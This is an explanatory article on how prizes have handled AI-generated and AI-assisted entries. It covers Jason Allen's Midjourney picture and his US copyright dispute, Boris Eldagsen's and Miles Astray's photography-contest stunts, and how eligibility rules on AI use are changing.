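# AI-Generated and AI-Assisted Work in Creative Prizes: Authorship, Eligibility Rules and Disputed Awards

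## What prizes reward and how generative AI enters creative work

A creative prize is an award that an organisation gives to a book, picture, photograph, song, film or game, usually chosen by a jury. Since 2022, some entrants have won such prizes with works made partly, and occasionally entirely, by generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or video in response to instructions. Some organisers had invited these entries. Others learned about the AI after the ceremony, or received an accusation that the winner denied. Organisers have let awards stand, taken them back or opened reviews, and several have rewritten their rules. Most of the disputes are about how much of a work a person must have made to count as its author, which prizes seldom had to specify before.

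### From prompt to work

Text-generating AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models (LLMs). A person types an instruction, called a prompt, and the software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The probabilities come from training, which adjusts the model's internal numbers over an enormous body of writing until its predictions come close to what people wrote.

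Computers produced verse and love letters long before LLMs, but by another method. *Reception of literature generated by artificial neural networks* (Husárová and Piorecký, 2022) traces the older line back to a love-letter program that the English computer scientist Christopher Strachey wrote in 1952. The program picked words from lists that a person had chosen and put them into sentence patterns that a person had fixed. With a neural network, the type of program to which LLMs belong, nobody supplies the words or the grammar for the particular text, which makes the human contribution harder to identify.

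The same prompt gives different results because the program draws the next token by chance. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Suppose the model gives "night" a probability of 80 per cent and "river" 20 per cent. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 "night" rises to about 94 per cent, and at T = 2 it falls to about 67. One different word early on changes the probabilities of all later words, so two replies to the same prompt soon diverge.

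Many image generators, including Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, start from an image of random specks, called noise. In training, the software adds noise to existing pictures and the network learns to estimate what to remove. To make a new picture, it removes a little noise at a time, and the prompt steers each step towards images that match the words. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, so a prize organiser who obtains a winner's prompt cannot normally reproduce the winning entry by running it.

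### Degrees of use

"Made with AI" covers a wide range of work. At one end, AI generates all of the words, images or sounds. In 2023 Shen Yang won a second prize in a Chinese science fiction contest with *The Land of Machine Memories*. According to *Award-Winning AI Literature*, Yu's running list of literary prizes given to works with known or suspected AI use, AI produced the story, its title, the illustrations and even the pen name over 66 rounds of prompting. The organiser had invited Shen and did not tell the judges about the experiment. The result is weak evidence that machines could match good writers, since 18 stories shared the second prize and 90 of roughly 200 entries won something.

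A writer may also revise generated passages. Rino Takinouchi's *Erinnerung* won an Excellence Award in 2026 at the Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award, a Japanese short-story prize. ChatGPT generated the initial material. Takinouchi fixed confused pronouns, dated phrases and broken logic, changed the title and the ending, and added the material on CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing technique.

Work is AI-assisted when a person writes it and AI helps with some task, such as suggesting ideas or doing research. Ruei-Jie Chang got the initial idea for *Stargazers* from ChatGPT, and the story won first prize in a 2024 writing contest at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Chang wrote the draft in a mix of Mandarin and English, then revised it after Claude had organised and translated it. Translation is hard to place on a scale of AI involvement because it adds little to the invention of a story, but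 the AI may choose many of the words.

Grammar and spelling help seems to be the mildest use. Luke Stoffel, whose memoir won a silver medal in 2026 from the Independent Book Publishers Association (IBPA), an American trade body, says he used ChatGPT for grammar and for "structural scaffolding", which already goes beyond correcting sentences. The last kind of use is AI features inside ordinary software, which people may use without thinking of them as AI. Adobe Photoshop, which photographers have long used to crop and adjust colour, has a Generative Fill command that replaces a selected part of a picture with newly generated pixels.

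A single label can hide these differences. The Hoshi organisers counted both *Erinnerung* and Shamizui's *Genome Tower* among the AI-assisted winners of 2026, although Yu reports that the disclosed use in *Genome Tower* was apparently limited to inventing the name of a fictional disease.

### How a prize handles an entry

Most prizes reward a finished work and set conditions that can be checked on paper. The State Library of Western Australia's *Poetry Book of the Year* (2026) guidelines describe a $15,000 prize for an outstanding poetry book by an author who lives in the state, and the book must have first gone on sale during 2025. Records can confirm the publication date and the author's address, but usually only the author knows first-hand how the poems were written.

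The entrant for a prize is often someone other than the author. Publishers commonly enter books and studios enter films and games, while authors themselves enter contests for unpublished manuscripts. Some prizes also let cultural institutions or their own jurors put a book forward. Whoever signs the entry form usually warrants (legally promises) that the work is original, that the named author made it and that it infringes nobody's rights. A publisher that signs is passing on what the author has told it. Most of this wording predates generative AI and fits it badly. A generated story may be original in the sense that it copies no existing text, even though the person who submitted it wrote none of its sentences.

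Jurors then read the entries, usually in large numbers and in stages. Under the Czech Book Award's *Internal Statutes*, the jury picks 20 titles, cuts them to seven and meets in Prague for a final vote. Some juries do not know who wrote the entries. In a contest for first books of poetry, the City of Kraków's *Książkowy Debiut Poetycki 2019* (2019), poets submitted 136 manuscripts under code names, and the winner, Ida Sieciechowicz, competed as "Ski Ba Bop". Anonymous reading protects unknown writers from favouritism, but it also removes what a juror might have known about the author, such as earlier books or a recognisable style.

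One category of the Prix Ars Electronica, an Austrian prize for media art, drew 1,430 submissions in 2025, from which five jurors chose fifteen works. In Ars Electronica's *Jury Statements 2025* (2025), the jurors explain that their criteria came out of the judging. Juries also tend to keep their deliberations private. Ji.hlava's *Statut Cena za nejlepší dokument*, the statute of a Czech prize for documentary books, provides for a secret ballot, keeps the vote counts unpublished and requires only a short written justification. It also bars jurors from voting on a book if they have close ties to its author or publisher. These rules are sensible protections against pressure and favouritism, but they were designed for the conduct of jurors and do not help to establish how an entrant worked.

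So doubts tend to arrive late, from readers, rivals or journalists. An organiser can then put the question to the entrant and ask for working records: drafts, timestamps, file metadata, notes, emails or original camera files that show how the work came about. It can also run the text through an AI detector, a program that estimates from the text alone whether a machine wrote it. After that it has to decide what to do with the award, and organisers have gone different ways, as several cases in Yu's list illustrate:

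- In 2024 the organisers of a poetry competition for migrant writers in Singapore announced eight winners and then recalled the entire list, because they had concluded that three of the winning entries were AI-generated. Their review relied partly on Scribbr and QuillBot, two companies' online writing tools. The five other winners lost their places on the list as well.
- Poetry.com, a website that runs monthly contests, said that the original winners for November and December 2024 had made their poems "with assistance" from AI. It changed the results and gave the prizes to other entrants.
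- The Japanese publisher AlphaPolis gave a web novel its grand prize and its readers' prize in 2025. The author said that AI had produced a large majority of the book. AlphaPolis cancelled the print edition and the planned manga and changed its rules, but press reports do not confirm that it formally took back either award.

The AlphaPolis case shows that the title of winner can be separated from the benefits that come with it, such as a book contract. For a new writer, the contract may well matter more than the title.

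### Kinds of rule

What an organiser can fairly do depends on the rules in force when the work was submitted. Prizes have adopted three kinds of rules, though a single prize may combine them.

A ban makes a work ineligible because the entrant used AI, either for any purpose or for purposes that the rule lists. A ban on generated prose would exclude *Erinnerung* but not Stoffel's memoir, whereas a ban on AI for any purpose would also exclude the memoir because of its grammar check. Bans are easy to state, and they answer the complaint that people who wrote every sentence should not have to compete with people who did not. They are difficult to enforce, however, because an organiser depends on the entrant's honesty or on evidence that may be hard to get. Broader bans also penalise more harmless uses of AI.

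A disclosure rule requires entrants to say whether and how they used AI. The Santa Barbara contest, for example, welcomed human, machine and hybrid entries and required every entrant to document the process. Such a rule is easy for an organiser to adopt, but it doesn't settle how jurors should use the information. If they quietly mark down everyone who admits to using AI, honest entrants are at a disadvantage to those who conceal it.

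A human-contribution test allows AI use but either requires the human part of the work to be large enough or judges only that part. The Grammys are the best-known example, and United States copyright law draws a comparable line by protecting only what a human author created. For works with many makers, this test draws the finest distinctions of the three, since it can separate a film's machine-made background from its human-written screenplay. It is also the hardest to apply, because someone must find out who did what and decide how much human work is enough.

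Many prizes have had no rule on AI. Stoffel says he disclosed his use of ChatGPT both in the book and in his submission, and the IBPA, which awarded him a silver medal, did not prohibit AI-assisted work in its guidelines. When an entrant discloses nothing, an organiser without a rule has to rely on the general promise of originality and authorship, and argue afterwards about whether that promise covered the use of AI.

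### Two early winners

Before 2022, artists who used AI in prize-winning literature mostly did so openly. In 2021 the Slovak poetry prize Zlatá vlna ("Golden Wave") went to *Výsledky vzniku* ("Outcomes of Origin"), a collection published under the name of Liza Gennart, a neural network. The poet Zuzana Husárová and the programmer Ľubomír Panák built Gennart from GPT-2, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2019, and gave it the biography of a young feminist living in Vienna.

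GPT-2 had learned mainly from English web pages, so Husárová and Panák fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on Slovak writing. The training collection contained 2,108 works, according to Schmarcová (2020). In *The creation process of a synthetic textual medium*, Husárová (2022) recounts asking poetry publishers and literary journals for their texts and explaining what the network would do with them; other texts came from free online collections. Training took about 48 hours. Forty of the poems were prompted with a keyword or phrase that also became the title, such as "Mother", "Death" or "Database", and another twenty were generated without a keyword. Husárová and Panák then chose which poems to print and, according to Yu, edited them lightly.

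Husárová calls the network the author of the text and herself and Panák the authors of Liza, an arrangement she names "frame authorship". But by her own description, the network has little of what people ordinarily mean by an author. She stresses that it has no wishes and isn't aware of writing words, and says that if a poem seems to comment on the present day, that is because she picked it from a stream of generated texts.

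The collection won an ordinary national poetry prize. The critic Ivana Hostová, in *Yes, and It Sometimes Is Like That, You Embrace Your Existence*, reports that the win came as a great shock to many. Yet the book itself described how the poems came about, and reviewers had discussed the machine in 2020. The award alone does not show whether the jury admired the poems or the idea. Reviewers felt that difficulty too. The critic Jan Škrob, whom Husárová and Piorecký quote, was willing to read the repetitions and the shifts between masculine and feminine grammar as a style, but missed the sense of meeting another person's inner world. Husárová is discussing the reception of her own book there, though Škrob's reservation is a criticism of it.

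The Robert Coover Award differs because its purpose is experiment. The Electronic Literature Organization's *Announcing Winners of 1st Coover Hayles Awards* (2014) describes it as a $1,000 annual prize for the best work of electronic literature, broadly writing that depends on a computer for the way people make or read it. The 2022 winner was *ReRites* by the digital poet David Jhave Johnston, whose project page describes the work as "Generated by a computer. Edited by a human" (Johnston, *ReRites*). Between May 2017 and May 2018, Johnston rose early, took fresh output from a neural network trained on contemporary poetry and other texts, and cut it down into poems, which he called carving. He filled a book a month. *‘A Shifting Surface World’*, an essay on the project, reports about 4,500 poems in the year, or roughly a dozen a day. On one sample day, the network generated 173,901 lines in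 an hour and 35 minutes, or about 30 a second.

The judges called the raw text "mostly nonsense, punctuated occasionally by serendipitous wonder", and praised the ritual and the felt weight of Johnston's labour (Electronic Literature Organization, 2022). In effect they rewarded what he had done with the machine's output, which they could do because he had documented it, including hours of video of the editing.

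Both books contained garbled phrases and grammatical errors that revealed their origin. Husárová and Piorecký argued that such flaws were part of the appeal, since readers could take them for art, and that generated texts without flaws would risk failing as literature. LLMs now write fluent prose and verse, so the clues that readers of Liza Gennart had are largely gone, and juries mostly depend on what entrants choose to tell them about how a book was made.

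## The Colorado State Fair, 2022: a winning Midjourney picture and the refusal of copyright

In August 2022 Jason Allen, who ran a tabletop games company in Colorado, won an art prize at the state fair with a picture that the image generator Midjourney had largely produced. He had named the program on his entry. The United States Copyright Office later refused his application to register the copyright, and Allen sued. His case has become the main American test of how much a person must contribute to an AI-generated image to be its legal author.

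### The picture and the prize

*Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* ("Space Opera Theatre") shows robed figures in an ornate hall, facing a huge round opening filled with light. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* (2023), which summarises letters from Allen's lawyer, gives the best account of how the picture was made. In his prompt, Allen first described the overall subject, then added a second description so that the program would combine two ideas. He then specified the genre, tone, degree of realism, use of colour, composition and period style.

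Allen says he entered revised prompts at least 624 times. Each time Midjourney returned a grid of four small images, which makes about 2,500 pictures by his count. He could also pick one and ask for four variations in roughly the same style and composition. He enlarged the image he liked and used Photoshop to remove a crack in the floor, a misshapen tower and dark marks in the city and the sky. He then enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI, a program that raises an image's resolution. The Copyright Office has only Allen's word for the figure of 624, because he has refused to show it his prompts.

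On 29 August 2022 the picture won first place and $300 in the fair's division for emerging, or non-professional, artists, in a category for digital art and digitally manipulated photography. Allen had entered as "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney", and the category was open to any artistic practice that used digital technology to make or present the work. The picture's eligibility was therefore much less open to dispute than it would have been in a contest for camera photographs.

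The two judges, Cal Duran and Dagny McKinley, said afterwards that they had not known Midjourney was an AI program, but that they would have given the picture first prize anyway. The fair let the award stand. Many artists were furious, but Allen had broken no rule and had disclosed more than the rules required. His disclosure failed because Midjourney had opened to the public only that July, and the people reading his entry did not recognize the name. A form that asked entrants to describe in ordinary words what the software had done would have worked better. The judges' claim that they would have voted the same way is weak evidence, since they were defending a decision they had already made.

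### Three refusals

Allen was less open with the Copyright Office. His application of 21 September 2022 named him as sole author and did not mention AI. An examiner knew the picture from the news and asked how he had made it. The Office then offered to consider registration if Allen excluded the parts that Midjourney had generated. He declined, and the Office refused his claim in December 2022 and again in June 2023. Its Review Board, which hears the final appeal within the agency, upheld the refusal on 5 September 2023.

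The U.S. Copyright Office's board reasoned that Allen's only contribution to the Midjourney image was the text he typed. Midjourney's documentation described prompts as influencing the result, and the board concluded that the program does not treat them as direct instructions, which would explain why a user might need hundreds of attempts. The board compared Allen to an artist who planted a wildflower garden in Chicago and claimed copyright in it. An appeals court rejected that claim in 2011 because a gardener chooses and places the plants, but natural forces determine most of the garden's appearance. In Allen's case, the board said, Midjourney's training data and the random starting noise determined most of the image's form.

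In June 2023 the Copyright Office accepted that Allen's Photoshop edits contained enough original authorship to register. The board was less sure, because Allen had filled the erased areas with a tool that generates the missing pixels, and it said it lacked the information to decide. His use of Gigapixel did not strengthen his claim, since he conceded that it adds nothing original.

Allen also warned that refusing copyright to generated material would leave a "void of ownership" that would trouble creators. The board answered that Congress had decided what copyright covers and the Office could not extend it. Allen objected that listing every tool and its share of the work would be a burden, but the Office asks only for a short statement, such as that some of the material was "generated by artificial intelligence". The board told him he could file a new application with such a statement.

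### How the Office tests for a human author

United States law protects "original works of authorship", and American courts have consistently taken this to mean human authorship. The leading case on AI is Thaler v. Perlmutter. In 2018, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture he attributed entirely to his own AI system, the Creativity Machine. The Copyright Office refused, and a district court upheld the refusal in 2023.

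Thaler's lawyers argued that nothing in the Copyright Act requires a human creator and that the Act has treated corporations as authors for more than a century, according to the Artificial Inventor Project, the group behind his case. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected this in 2025, finding that several of the Act's provisions make sense only if authors are people: copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to a widow or widower, and an application must give the author's nationality or home. A company can own its employees' work and count as its author, but a human being has to create it. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which leaves the appeals court's ruling in place but does not endorse it.

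Thaler also argued on appeal that he had played a controlling part in making the picture. The courts would not consider this because he had told the Copyright Office the opposite, according to CALI's casebook chapter *Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The ruling therefore covers only works with no human author. The law firm Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* describes Allen's lawsuit as the case that will address what the ruling left open, which is the status of works a person made with an AI system.

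The Copyright Office has a procedure for such mixed works. It rests on a question that the head of the Office put in 1965, when computers were first producing music and drawings: was the computer merely an assisting instrument, or had a machine conceived and carried out the creative elements? In practice an examiner works through four steps:

1. Separate the idea from the expression, which is the lawyers' word for the particular words, lines, shapes and colours of a work. Copyright never protects ideas.
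2. For each AI-generated part, ask who determined the expression. If the program did, nobody can claim that part.
3. Look for what the person added, changed, selected or arranged. The person can claim this if it shows at least a little creativity.
4. If the AI-generated part is more than trivial, require the applicant to exclude it. If the applicant won't, refuse the registration.

The Copyright Office refused Allen's application because he would not exclude the Midjourney image, so it never had to decide how much of the rest of the work he could claim.

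In January 2025 the Office published *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability*, which explained why prompts alone are not enough for copyright. A prompt conveys an idea, and the program fills in the rest. The report's example was a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper. The prompt was long, but it did not specify the cat's breed, colouring or pose, and the program had given the animal a human hand. The Office thought that revising a prompt and running it again does not change this, because the user is accepting or rejecting the system's interpretations. It added that it might reach a different conclusion if programs came to give users enough control.

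Selecting, arranging and modifying are different because the person's decisions remain visible in the finished work. The Office had applied this distinction in 2023 to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kristina Kashtanova with images from Midjourney. It refused to protect the individual images but registered the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the images with the text.

*A Single Piece of American Cheese* went further, since everything visible in it came from a generator. Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI image company Invoke, began with one generated image and made about 35 changes, each time marking an area for the program to fill and choosing among the results. The Office first refused to register the picture, then registered it on 30 January 2025 after Keirsey's company supplied an explanation and a time-lapse video of the process. The registration covers his selection,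 coordination and arrangement of the generated material, but not the individual generated pieces. No court has reviewed the registration.

Keirsey obtained copyright registration after about 35 edits because he could show, with a recording, that he had decided what would go in particular areas of the picture. Allen had written 624 prompts but could show that kind of control only over the blemishes he had painted out.

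### The camera argument

Allen sued Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, in the federal district court in Colorado on 26 September 2024. In August 2025 he asked Judge William J. Martinez to decide the case, Allen v. Perlmutter, without a trial, and the government made the same request in January 2026.

Allen's central comparison is with photography. He argued that in a literal sense "the camera captures and develops the photograph" (quoted in Mondaq's *It Is Striking, It Is Award-Winning, Is It Entitled to Copyright Protection?*), yet nobody doubts that the photographer is the author. In 1884 the US Supreme Court held that Napoleon Sarony was the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde, even though a machine had made the image, because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies and arranged the light. Allen says that he too had a mental picture and worked towards it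 through hundreds of decisions about subject, tone, colour and style.

Allen makes two further arguments, according to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025). The first is that the law requires only minimal creativity, which a picture that "literally won a state art competition" must exceed. The second is that courts have never refused protection because of an artist's method or because chance played a part, as it does in many photographs. He also relies on a 1951 decision about engravings, in which the judge remarked that an engraver startled by a clap of thunder could adopt the resulting slip as part of the work.

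The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) accepts that authors may use machines and need not do the physical work themselves. A man who compiled a map and told a printer exactly how to prepare it was its author, because the printer only had to transcribe what he had specified. But a businesswoman who told programmers what her software should do was not an author of the code. The government argues that Allen is in her position, and compares him to an art collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and turns down several versions before accepting one.

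Most of the evidence concerns how loosely Midjourney followed users' prompts. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped jugs that differed in shape, shade and eye colour. A request for a happy white rabbit with low ears produced several rabbits with raised ears and one that looked unhappy. Midjourney warned in its instructions that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. By contrast, Sarony's decisions about Wilde's pose and lighting showed directly in the photograph, and copyright in a photograph protects only what comes from such decisions.

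The U.S. Copyright Office says that randomness does not itself rule out copyright, but that here it shows how much of the picture came from somewhere other than Allen. The remark about thunder concerned an engraver's own slip, and in the Office's view it does not let people claim as their own what someone or something else has made. Allen conceded that picking out a shell on a beach may not make a person its owner.

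The government's brief understates Allen's control over the picture. The government argues that nothing suggests his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th, and that at each stage he could only accept a whole image or try again. But the same brief describes the variations feature, which makes new images that resemble a chosen one. By choosing repeatedly, Allen could steer the picture in a general direction, even though he could not decide which details would change. He had more control than someone picking up a shell, but much less than a photographer, who decides where to stand and when to press the shutter.

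Allen's own case is weak on evidence. He kept his prompts secret because, he said, revealing them would be like explaining a magic trick. The court reviews the Office's decision on the file the Office had, which does not include the prompts, so he cannot show which visible features he asked for. According to the Office, he never claimed to have specified the number of figures, the colour of their dresses or the position of the lights.

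The judge decides independently what the Copyright Act means by an author, but defers heavily to the Office on facts such as how Midjourney behaved in 2022. That favours the government, since its case depends so much on those facts. Even if Allen wins, he might not get a certificate. The Office argues that a court may only send the application back to be reconsidered.

A ruling may also be narrower than either side's supporters hope. The government says the case does not concern newer models, released since early 2025, which let users edit an image step by step in plain English. Someone who asks such a model to make one dress red and change nothing else has a much better claim to have decided its colour.

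Allen filed his last brief on 27 February 2026. The case was still pending on 28 May 2026, when the law firm Faegre Drinker described it in *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

### A Chinese court finds an author

The Beijing Internet Court took a position close to Allen's in Li v. Liu, decided on 27 November 2023. Li had used Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman and posted it on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. Li sued after Liu, a blogger, published the picture online next to a poem, without the watermark identifying Li.

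Unlike Allen, Li showed in court how he had made the picture. He had chosen the model, written about 150 prompt terms, including a long list of things the image should not contain, and set technical parameters such as the picture's proportions. After the first result, he added terms and changed settings until he was satisfied. He also demonstrated that changing a single term or setting produced a different picture. The court held that the picture was a work and Li was its author, because the process reflected his aesthetic choices and personal judgement. It ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

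The court said the AI system could not be the author because it is not a person. Its developers were not the authors either, because they built the tool but did not decide what Li would make with it. Like Allen, the judges compared AI tools to cameras. They reasoned that phones now do much of the work photographers once did by hand, yet people still own the copyright in their phone pictures if they put some original thought into them.

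That comparison is the best argument on Allen's side, because it shows how little creativity American law requires in an ordinary snapshot. But the Copyright Office could use Li's demonstration to support its own position. It would say that if a small change in a number alters the whole picture, the number does not express anything the user had in mind. The Beijing court looked for creativity in the process of choosing, while the American Office looks for features of the finished image that a person determined.

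Chinese courts have since protected some generated pictures but not others. A court in Changshu, near Shanghai, upheld copyright in an image of a half-heart by the water that its maker had produced with Midjourney and then altered in Photoshop. It awarded 10,000 yuan for copying the picture, but found that a company's physical installation on the same theme had taken only the idea. In nearby Zhangjiagang, a designer lost a case over generated pictures of a children's chair with butterfly wings because he could not reproduce the images or show original records of how he had adjusted them. In a case publicised in 2025, the Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a copyright claim to a picture of a cat pendant because the plaintiff offered only a later simulation of the creative process as evidence.

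Under these rulings, a person who prompts an image generator can own the copyright in the result in China, but only if they have working records that prove what they chose and when. Allen might have succeeded there if he had been willing to reveal his prompts.

Since 1988, British law has expressly protected computer-generated works with no human author, and it treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for the work as the author. Under that wording, Allen could claim copyright in the Midjourney image without showing that he controlled its details.

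### One picture, two decisions

The fair and the Copyright Office were judging different things, although Allen thinks his prize helps his legal case. Duran and McKinley had to choose the best picture in a category open to digital methods. Under the Office's manual, examiners must ignore artistic merit, and the Office says it never found the picture lacking in creativity. It objected that much of the creativity was not Allen's, and even an excellent picture can lack a human author.

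The consequences also differ. A fair's decision denies the other entrants in one category $300 and a ribbon, whereas copyright binds everybody, usually until 70 years after the author's death, and registration lets the owner sue. It is therefore reasonable for the state to look more carefully at what a person made before granting copyright, and for a fair to reward effort, taste and a good eye, even though none of these is enough for copyright. American courts have rejected labour as a reason to protect a work, whereas the Coover jurors praised David Jhave Johnston for the labour he put into his.

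The Copyright Office can protect Allen's retouching without protecting the rest of the image, but a prize usually has to go to a whole work, as it did at the fair. This makes prize decisions cruder and explains why organisers often want a simple rule about AI. Some prizes are meant to honour an author as well as a work. The legal question is more relevant to them, although their idea of an author may not match the law's.

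Allen has planned to sell oil-print reproductions of the picture, according to 404 Media's *Creator of Infamous AI Painting Tells Court He's a Real Artist*. The Office's decision does not prevent this, but if the Office is right, anyone else may also print and sell the image that Midjourney generated, as long as they leave out what Allen's retouching added.

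## Photography contests: Boris Eldagsen, Miles Astray and the checking of original files

Less than seven months after the Colorado fair, an AI-generated picture won a category in one of the world's best-known photography contests. The following year, a photographer placed in another contest's AI category with a real photograph. Both entrants revealed what they had done, so the facts are fairly clear, apart from a dispute about what the first contest's organisers knew.

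### Boris Eldagsen and *The Electrician*

Boris Eldagsen, a Berlin artist who had worked in photography for three decades, made *Pseudomnesia: The Electrician* with DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI. It resembles a black-and-white family portrait from the 1940s, with an older woman half hidden behind a younger one and a man's hand reaching in from outside the frame. He told Foster (2023), in the interview *Boris Eldagsen*, that the picture took twenty stages. He rewrote prompts and had the program regenerate selected areas and extend the picture past its edges. He probably controlled more of the detail than Jason Allen had in Colorado, yet he claimed less for the result. He calls such works "images" and insists they are not photographs.

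In December 2022 Eldagsen entered the picture in the Open competition of the Sony World Photography Awards. The rules allowed "any device", so he sent it without saying how he had made it. He says he entered three contests to see how far he could get and was a finalist in all of them, whereas none of the real photographs he had submitted in earlier years had been shortlisted. Eric Schlosser, the art director of the Tbilisi Art Fair, was the Open competition's only judge that year.

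*Sony World Photography Awards 2023* (Eldagsen, 2023) gives the photographer's account of what followed. In January the organisers asked him for a larger file and the picture's publication history. He argues that anyone who had followed up this information would have seen that he worked with AI, but he concedes that he had not told the organisers so. On 2 March 2023 they told him he had won the Creative category. On 3 March he wrote to explain his use of AI generators and proposed a panel discussion. He told Foster that he also offered to disqualify himself. On 7 March the organisers replied that he could keep the award. A week later, when they announced the winners and reporters began asking about the picture, a press officer wrote to Eldagsen, saying he had no information except the title of the series.

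The organisers gave a different account in a statement that *The camera never lies?* (Seymour, 2023) printed in full. They said Eldagsen had confirmed the "co-creation" of the image with AI before the announcement on 14 March, and that they had judged it suitable for a category that welcomes experiment. A spokesperson also said the judges had known the image was AI-generated when they gave it the prize.

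Both sides agree that the organisers knew the image was AI-generated before the public did, but they disagree about whether Schlosser knew when he chose it. The organisers' statement gives no date for the disclosure, and a remark it quotes from Eldagsen, about his interests shifting after two decades of photography, closely matches the email he dates to 3 March, the day after he heard that he had won. His chronology is therefore better supported, although he is an interested party and Schlosser could have recognised a generated image without help from the entry form.

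At the London ceremony on 13 April, Eldagsen walked on stage uninvited and turned the prize down. He said that AI images and photographs are different things and should not compete. He had applied "as a cheeky monkey" to find out whether contests were ready for AI, and concluded that they were not. The organisers removed the picture from their website and the exhibition. They accused him of "deliberate attempts at misleading us", which in their view invalidated the promises he had made on entering. The accusation is hard to reconcile with their claim that they knew about the AI and approved of it. It makes some sense as a complaint about his motives, but by then they had known for nearly six weeks how he had made the picture and had let the award stand.

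### Miles Astray's flamingo

In 2022 the photographer and writer who works as Miles Astray photographed a flamingo scratching its belly on a beach in Aruba. Its neck was tucked under its body, so it looks headless in the picture. He entered the photograph, *F L A M I N G O N E*, in the AI category of the 1839 Awards, a new contest whose jurors included people from the New York Times, Getty Images and Christie's. The jury gave it third place, and it won the public vote.

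Astray learned this on 11 June 2024 and told the organisers that the photograph was real. By the next day they had disqualified it, according to CBS News' *A real photo took two honors in an AI competition*. They later added a note that only images created by AI may enter the AI category. Lily Fierman, who directs the company behind the awards, praised his message but told Hyperallergic, in *Real Photographer Beats Out Robots in AI Art Competition*, that she did not want to deprive the other artists of their chance to win. Astray agreed with the decision.

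In *I won an AI image award with a real photo*, Astray (2024) wrote that he wanted to prove that nature and its photographers can still beat the machine, and that people are not ready for images they can no longer tell apart from reality. The jury placed two other entries above the flamingo, which gives little support to the first point. The public vote supports it better. But the photograph may have done well because it looked AI-generated. Fierman told CBS News it was "just surreal enough" to pass for AI.

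Both results show that juries rely on a contest's category to know what kind of picture they are judging. Schlosser was judging a photography contest and Astray's jurors were judging an AI category, and neither contest asked them to work out where a picture came from. Astray made the same point in Scientific American's *How This Real Image Won an AI Photo Competition*, saying nobody could have expected a real photo there. So the stunts do not measure how well an alert juror can tell generated pictures from photographs. They are also single cases that became famous because they worked, and few people hear about a generated picture that a jury rejects in the first round.

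Asking jurors to be more suspicious would risk the rejection of genuine photographs. According to Artnet News, one contest disqualified Suzi Dougherty's real photograph because it mistook the picture for AI.

### World Press Photo changes its mind

The origin of a picture matters more in news photography than in a category for experiments, because a news prize endorses the picture as a record of an event. In November 2023 World Press Photo, the foundation that runs the leading photojournalism contest, announced that it would allow generative AI in one category, Open Format. Camera photographs had to remain the source and central part of each entry, and entrants had to say whether they had used AI and how much. The foundation would still disqualify entries consisting only of generated images.

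The World Press Photo Foundation argued that it was illogical to restrict the tools used for the non-photographic parts of Open Format entries. The category existed for unconventional storytelling, and several past winners had laid drawings or text over their photographs. Its 2023 winner, Mohamed Mahdy, had combined his own photographs with found ones in a kind of collage, as PetaPixel's *World Press Photo Contest Backtracks on AI After Photographer Backlash* (2023) describes.

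Domus' *World's top photojournalism prize says no to AI-improved pictures* (2023) reports that photojournalists objected that AI images of any kind contradicted the profession's commitment to documenting real events and would set a dangerous precedent. The foundation withdrew the plan on 20 November, days after it became public, in *Rules change prohibits generative AI images in all categories* (2023). The critics were right about the main risk, because visitors to a travelling exhibition see the name of the prize before they read the rules of a category. The plan would also have committed the foundation to a human-contribution test, deciding for each entry whether photography was still "central".

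Open Format is not among the categories of the 2026 contest. World Press Photo's *2026 Contest Judging Procedures* set these limits on software:

- Photographers may make limited use of AI tools for reducing noise, for adjusting levels, colour and contrast automatically, and for selecting an object in order to adjust it separately.
- They may not submit generated images or use generative fill, and doing so means automatic disqualification.
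- They may not use AI tools that enlarge a picture, such as Adobe Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI.
- They may use a phone only in its standard mode, without HDR (which merges several exposures), portrait mode, creative lighting effects or panorama.

A permitted tool must not change the image significantly, add information to it or remove information that the camera captured. Enlargers are banned because they invent plausible detail to fill the extra pixels. Allen had conceded to the Copyright Office that his enlarger added nothing original. The photojournalists object that such a program adds detail that was never in front of the lens.

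Noise reduction is less clear-cut, since an AI program that removes specks also has to estimate what lay beneath them. The rules leave the permitted extent to the organisers and the jury, so photographers cannot know the exact limit beforehand. The foundation's *Frequently asked questions* confirm that it still prohibits generative fill and fully generated images for the 2027 contest, which opens for entries on 1 December 2026.

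### Where other contests draw the line

Eldagsen's *The Electrician* would now be ineligible for the Sony awards. Under the 2026 rules for the World Photography Organisation's *Open competition*, every entry must begin as an analogue or digital photograph, and "Computer generated content cannot be the origin of the Entry". Photographers may manipulate their pictures but must describe the extent of the changes, and the organisers may ask for the original file. The 2027 rules for the organisation's *Series competition*, which is open until 12 January, contain the same clause. A real photograph with a generated sky might be acceptable if the entrant described the change, because the clause restricts only the picture's origin.

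LCE Group's *AI Policy v1* (2026), written for a British camera retailer's contest, uses a stricter definition. It covers any alteration that adds synthetic content no camera captured, which would include the sky.

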